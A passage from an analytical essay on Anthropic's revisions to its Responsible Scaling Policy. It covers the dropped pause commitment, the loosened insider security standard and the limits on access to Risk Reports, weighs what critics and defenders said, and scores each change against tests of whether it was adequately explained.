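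Anthropic did discuss one alternative, defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund list milder measures that Anthropic could have combined with the change, such as committing to a minimum level of staff or investment for its Roadmap goals, or requiring its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability.

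The most obvious alternative was to keep part of the pause commitment. Anthropic's doubts concerned ASL-4 and above. It had implemented ASL-3 unilaterally and "at reasonable costs," and it was promising to maintain those protections, so it could have kept its promise to pause if they failed. Instead it dropped the whole promise, much as NHTSA gave up on requiring airbags because it doubted that automatic seatbelts would be effective. Williams and Freund note that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it kept.

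Williams and Freund also found changes that Anthropic didn't explain. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks its policy covers. It also removed references to cyberattacks, which it had listed as a capability to keep assessing. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic now considers these unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be right, but because Anthropic hasn't given its reason, nuclear experts can't dispute it.

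Anthropic also deleted the old policy's threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make a documented case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On February 10, Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed this threshold but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult." The deletion came two weeks later. The loss may be small, since Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model and its new Risk Reports cover similar ground, but the company still should have explained the deletion.

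### Reliance and comment

Anthropic didn't discuss people who had relied on the promise, though there is evidence that some took it seriously. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast." When someone complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy." Hubinger later explained that he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that the policy had played "some role" in recruiting, and that employees had made the commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be.

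Most of this evidence shows what people heard, but not whether they gave anything up because of it. Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise the policy. Under *Regents*, both facts might have justified giving people's reliance little weight, but Anthropic would still have had to consider it.

Anthropic had plenty of time to ask for public comment on the new policy. According to Thomas, many employees could see early discussion of something like it in January 2025, and even more could see drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. But Anthropic didn't publish a draft for comment, and it released the final version on the day it took effect.

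Anthropic loosened its notice rule at the same time. In version 2.2, it had promised to publish any new version "before any changes take effect." In version 3.0, it promised to publish "prior to or on" the effective date, and it didn't mention the difference in the change log.

### Defenders and critics

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to see it more favorably. Their best argument is that an honest refusal is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so in their view the public lost less than it seemed to and gained the Risk Reports. Mowshowitz summarizes Karnofsky as arguing that companies don't know enough about the future to choose binding commitments wisely, so they end up stuck with bad ones.

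Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, and he doesn't think it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that Anthropic benefited from a promise that other people believed, and he thinks it should lose some trust for breaking that promise, even if breaking it was right. The old exception read like an emergency measure, and he thinks the new position goes well beyond it because Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold before its rivals do.

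Other critics worry more about the effects on safety. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a clear line at which development stops, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz also quotes a forum reply from I.M.J. McInnis, who argues that political will depends partly on what developers tell the public. McInnis thinks that if competition is forcing Anthropic to give up something that protects people, it should say so as loudly as it can. Garrison Lovely, also quoted by Mowshowitz, writes that self-regulation "is and has always been a farce" and that Anthropic should have foreseen that it couldn't keep these promises.

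The critics seem right that the promise was worth something even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Breaking it openly would have embarrassed the company when a model became dangerous, and the embarrassment might have drawn attention to the danger. Williams and Freund themselves make a similar point when they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction.

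Anthropic's actions since then support both sides a little. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, nearly three months before its deadline. So a nonbinding goal can still lead a company to act, although Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

Then, on November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for a long time at real cost. It is too early to tell whether this pause will qualify. It applies to general release, and because Anthropic chose to pause, it can end the pause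 without showing anyone that the danger has passed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," though he wants to slow it down.

### Two smaller loosenings

Version 2.2 loosened the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The earlier standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government had recruited them. Anthropic called this a "minor revision."

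Experts can test Anthropic's argument that people were more likely to defeat the safeguards than to steal the model. But one employee who stole a model could post it online for everyone, so the small number of possible thieves isn't very reassuring.

The word "sophisticated" is also misleading. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, which could include a fairly ordinary engineer. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later the same month, so it relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it. It didn't mention this in the change log.

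The July 2026 change, which guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports to only 200 employees, was much less serious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promised everyone else with regular clearance a minimally redacted copy. This was a retreat from version 3.0 but not from version 2.2, under which most staff got only summaries of the equivalent reports. But Anthropic had justified wide access partly by saying that employees could object if the public version hid too much, and it didn't discuss whether 200 readers, whom it would presumably choose, would be as likely to object.

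Another change in version 3.4 may matter more. Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated AI research would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. This narrower reading of the threshold is a loosening. Anthropic did give a proper reason: it wants to detect AI progress feeding on itself, and steady progress gives less cause to expect that.

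### Scoring the three changes

The scores for version 3.4 cover only the change in who may read the reports.

| Test | Version 2.2: insiders | Version 3.0: the pause | Version 3.4: report readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic admit the change? | Yes, but it calls the change minor. | Mostly. The announcement omits the pause. | Yes |
| Does it support its reasons with evidence? | Partly. The argument is testable but has no figures. | Partly. The evidence is good on ambiguity and weak on impossibility. | Partly. The reason is plausible but has no figures. |
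| Does it discuss the obvious alternative? | No | No. It could have kept the pause for ASL-3. | Partly. Other staff get a redacted copy, but it doesn't explain the number 200. |
| Does it confront what it said before? | Partly. It describes the old exclusion but not the reason for it. | No. It ignores "achievable" and misdescribes the exception. | Partly. It still values employees' objections but doesn't ask whether 200 readers are enough. |
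| Does it consider who relied on the old text? | No | No | No |
| Did it invite public comment first? | No | No | No |
| Did it give its reasons at the time? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it explain what is different now? | No | Partly. Governments did less than it had hoped. | Yes. The company has grown. |

The table gives every test the same weight, so the columns look more alike than they should. Failing to explain the decision to drop the whole pause could matter far more than failing to explain the number of readers, which is a minor fault.

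### What an explanation duty would have changed

Suppose the model clause from the previous section had applied to all three changes. For version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to print the old promise next to the new one, list everything it was deleting, and state when someone first proposed the change. Commenters would have had 21 days to ask about nuclear weapons, the exception in the footnote, and the claim that the safeguards were achievable. The clause would have fixed most of the defects in Anthropic's explanation.

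Review probably wouldn't have changed the main decision. Anthropic's leaders believed that pausing alone would make the world less safe, and nobody can test that belief in advance. A reviewer would have struggled to call the belief unreasonable when careful outsiders such as Williams and Freund largely agreed with it. But the reviewer could fairly have blocked the part of the change that covered ASL-3, since none of the company's reasons applied to it. Anthropic would then probably have kept a narrower promise to pause.

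A duty might have had a more immediate effect in May 2025. The old security standard would have stayed in place for at least 35 days while Anthropic was preparing to activate ASL-3. The company would have had to protect the model against more of its own employees, rely on temporary measures, or wait. In July 2026, Anthropic would probably have made the same decision and added a sentence about the number 200.

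On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it hadn't restored the pause commitment. Its November finding about AI research shows what it gave up. The old policy had a similar threshold, which also counted projected progress and required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic has redefined the threshold, so the old one might not have been met. If it had been, the company would have had to protect its models from theft by governments, hold back, or publicly invoke the exception and acknowledge the danger. Under version 3.4, it has to improve its security research, monitoring and testing, and get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It has to delay development only if it is clearly ahead of its rivals or if they have all contained the risk and it hasn't.
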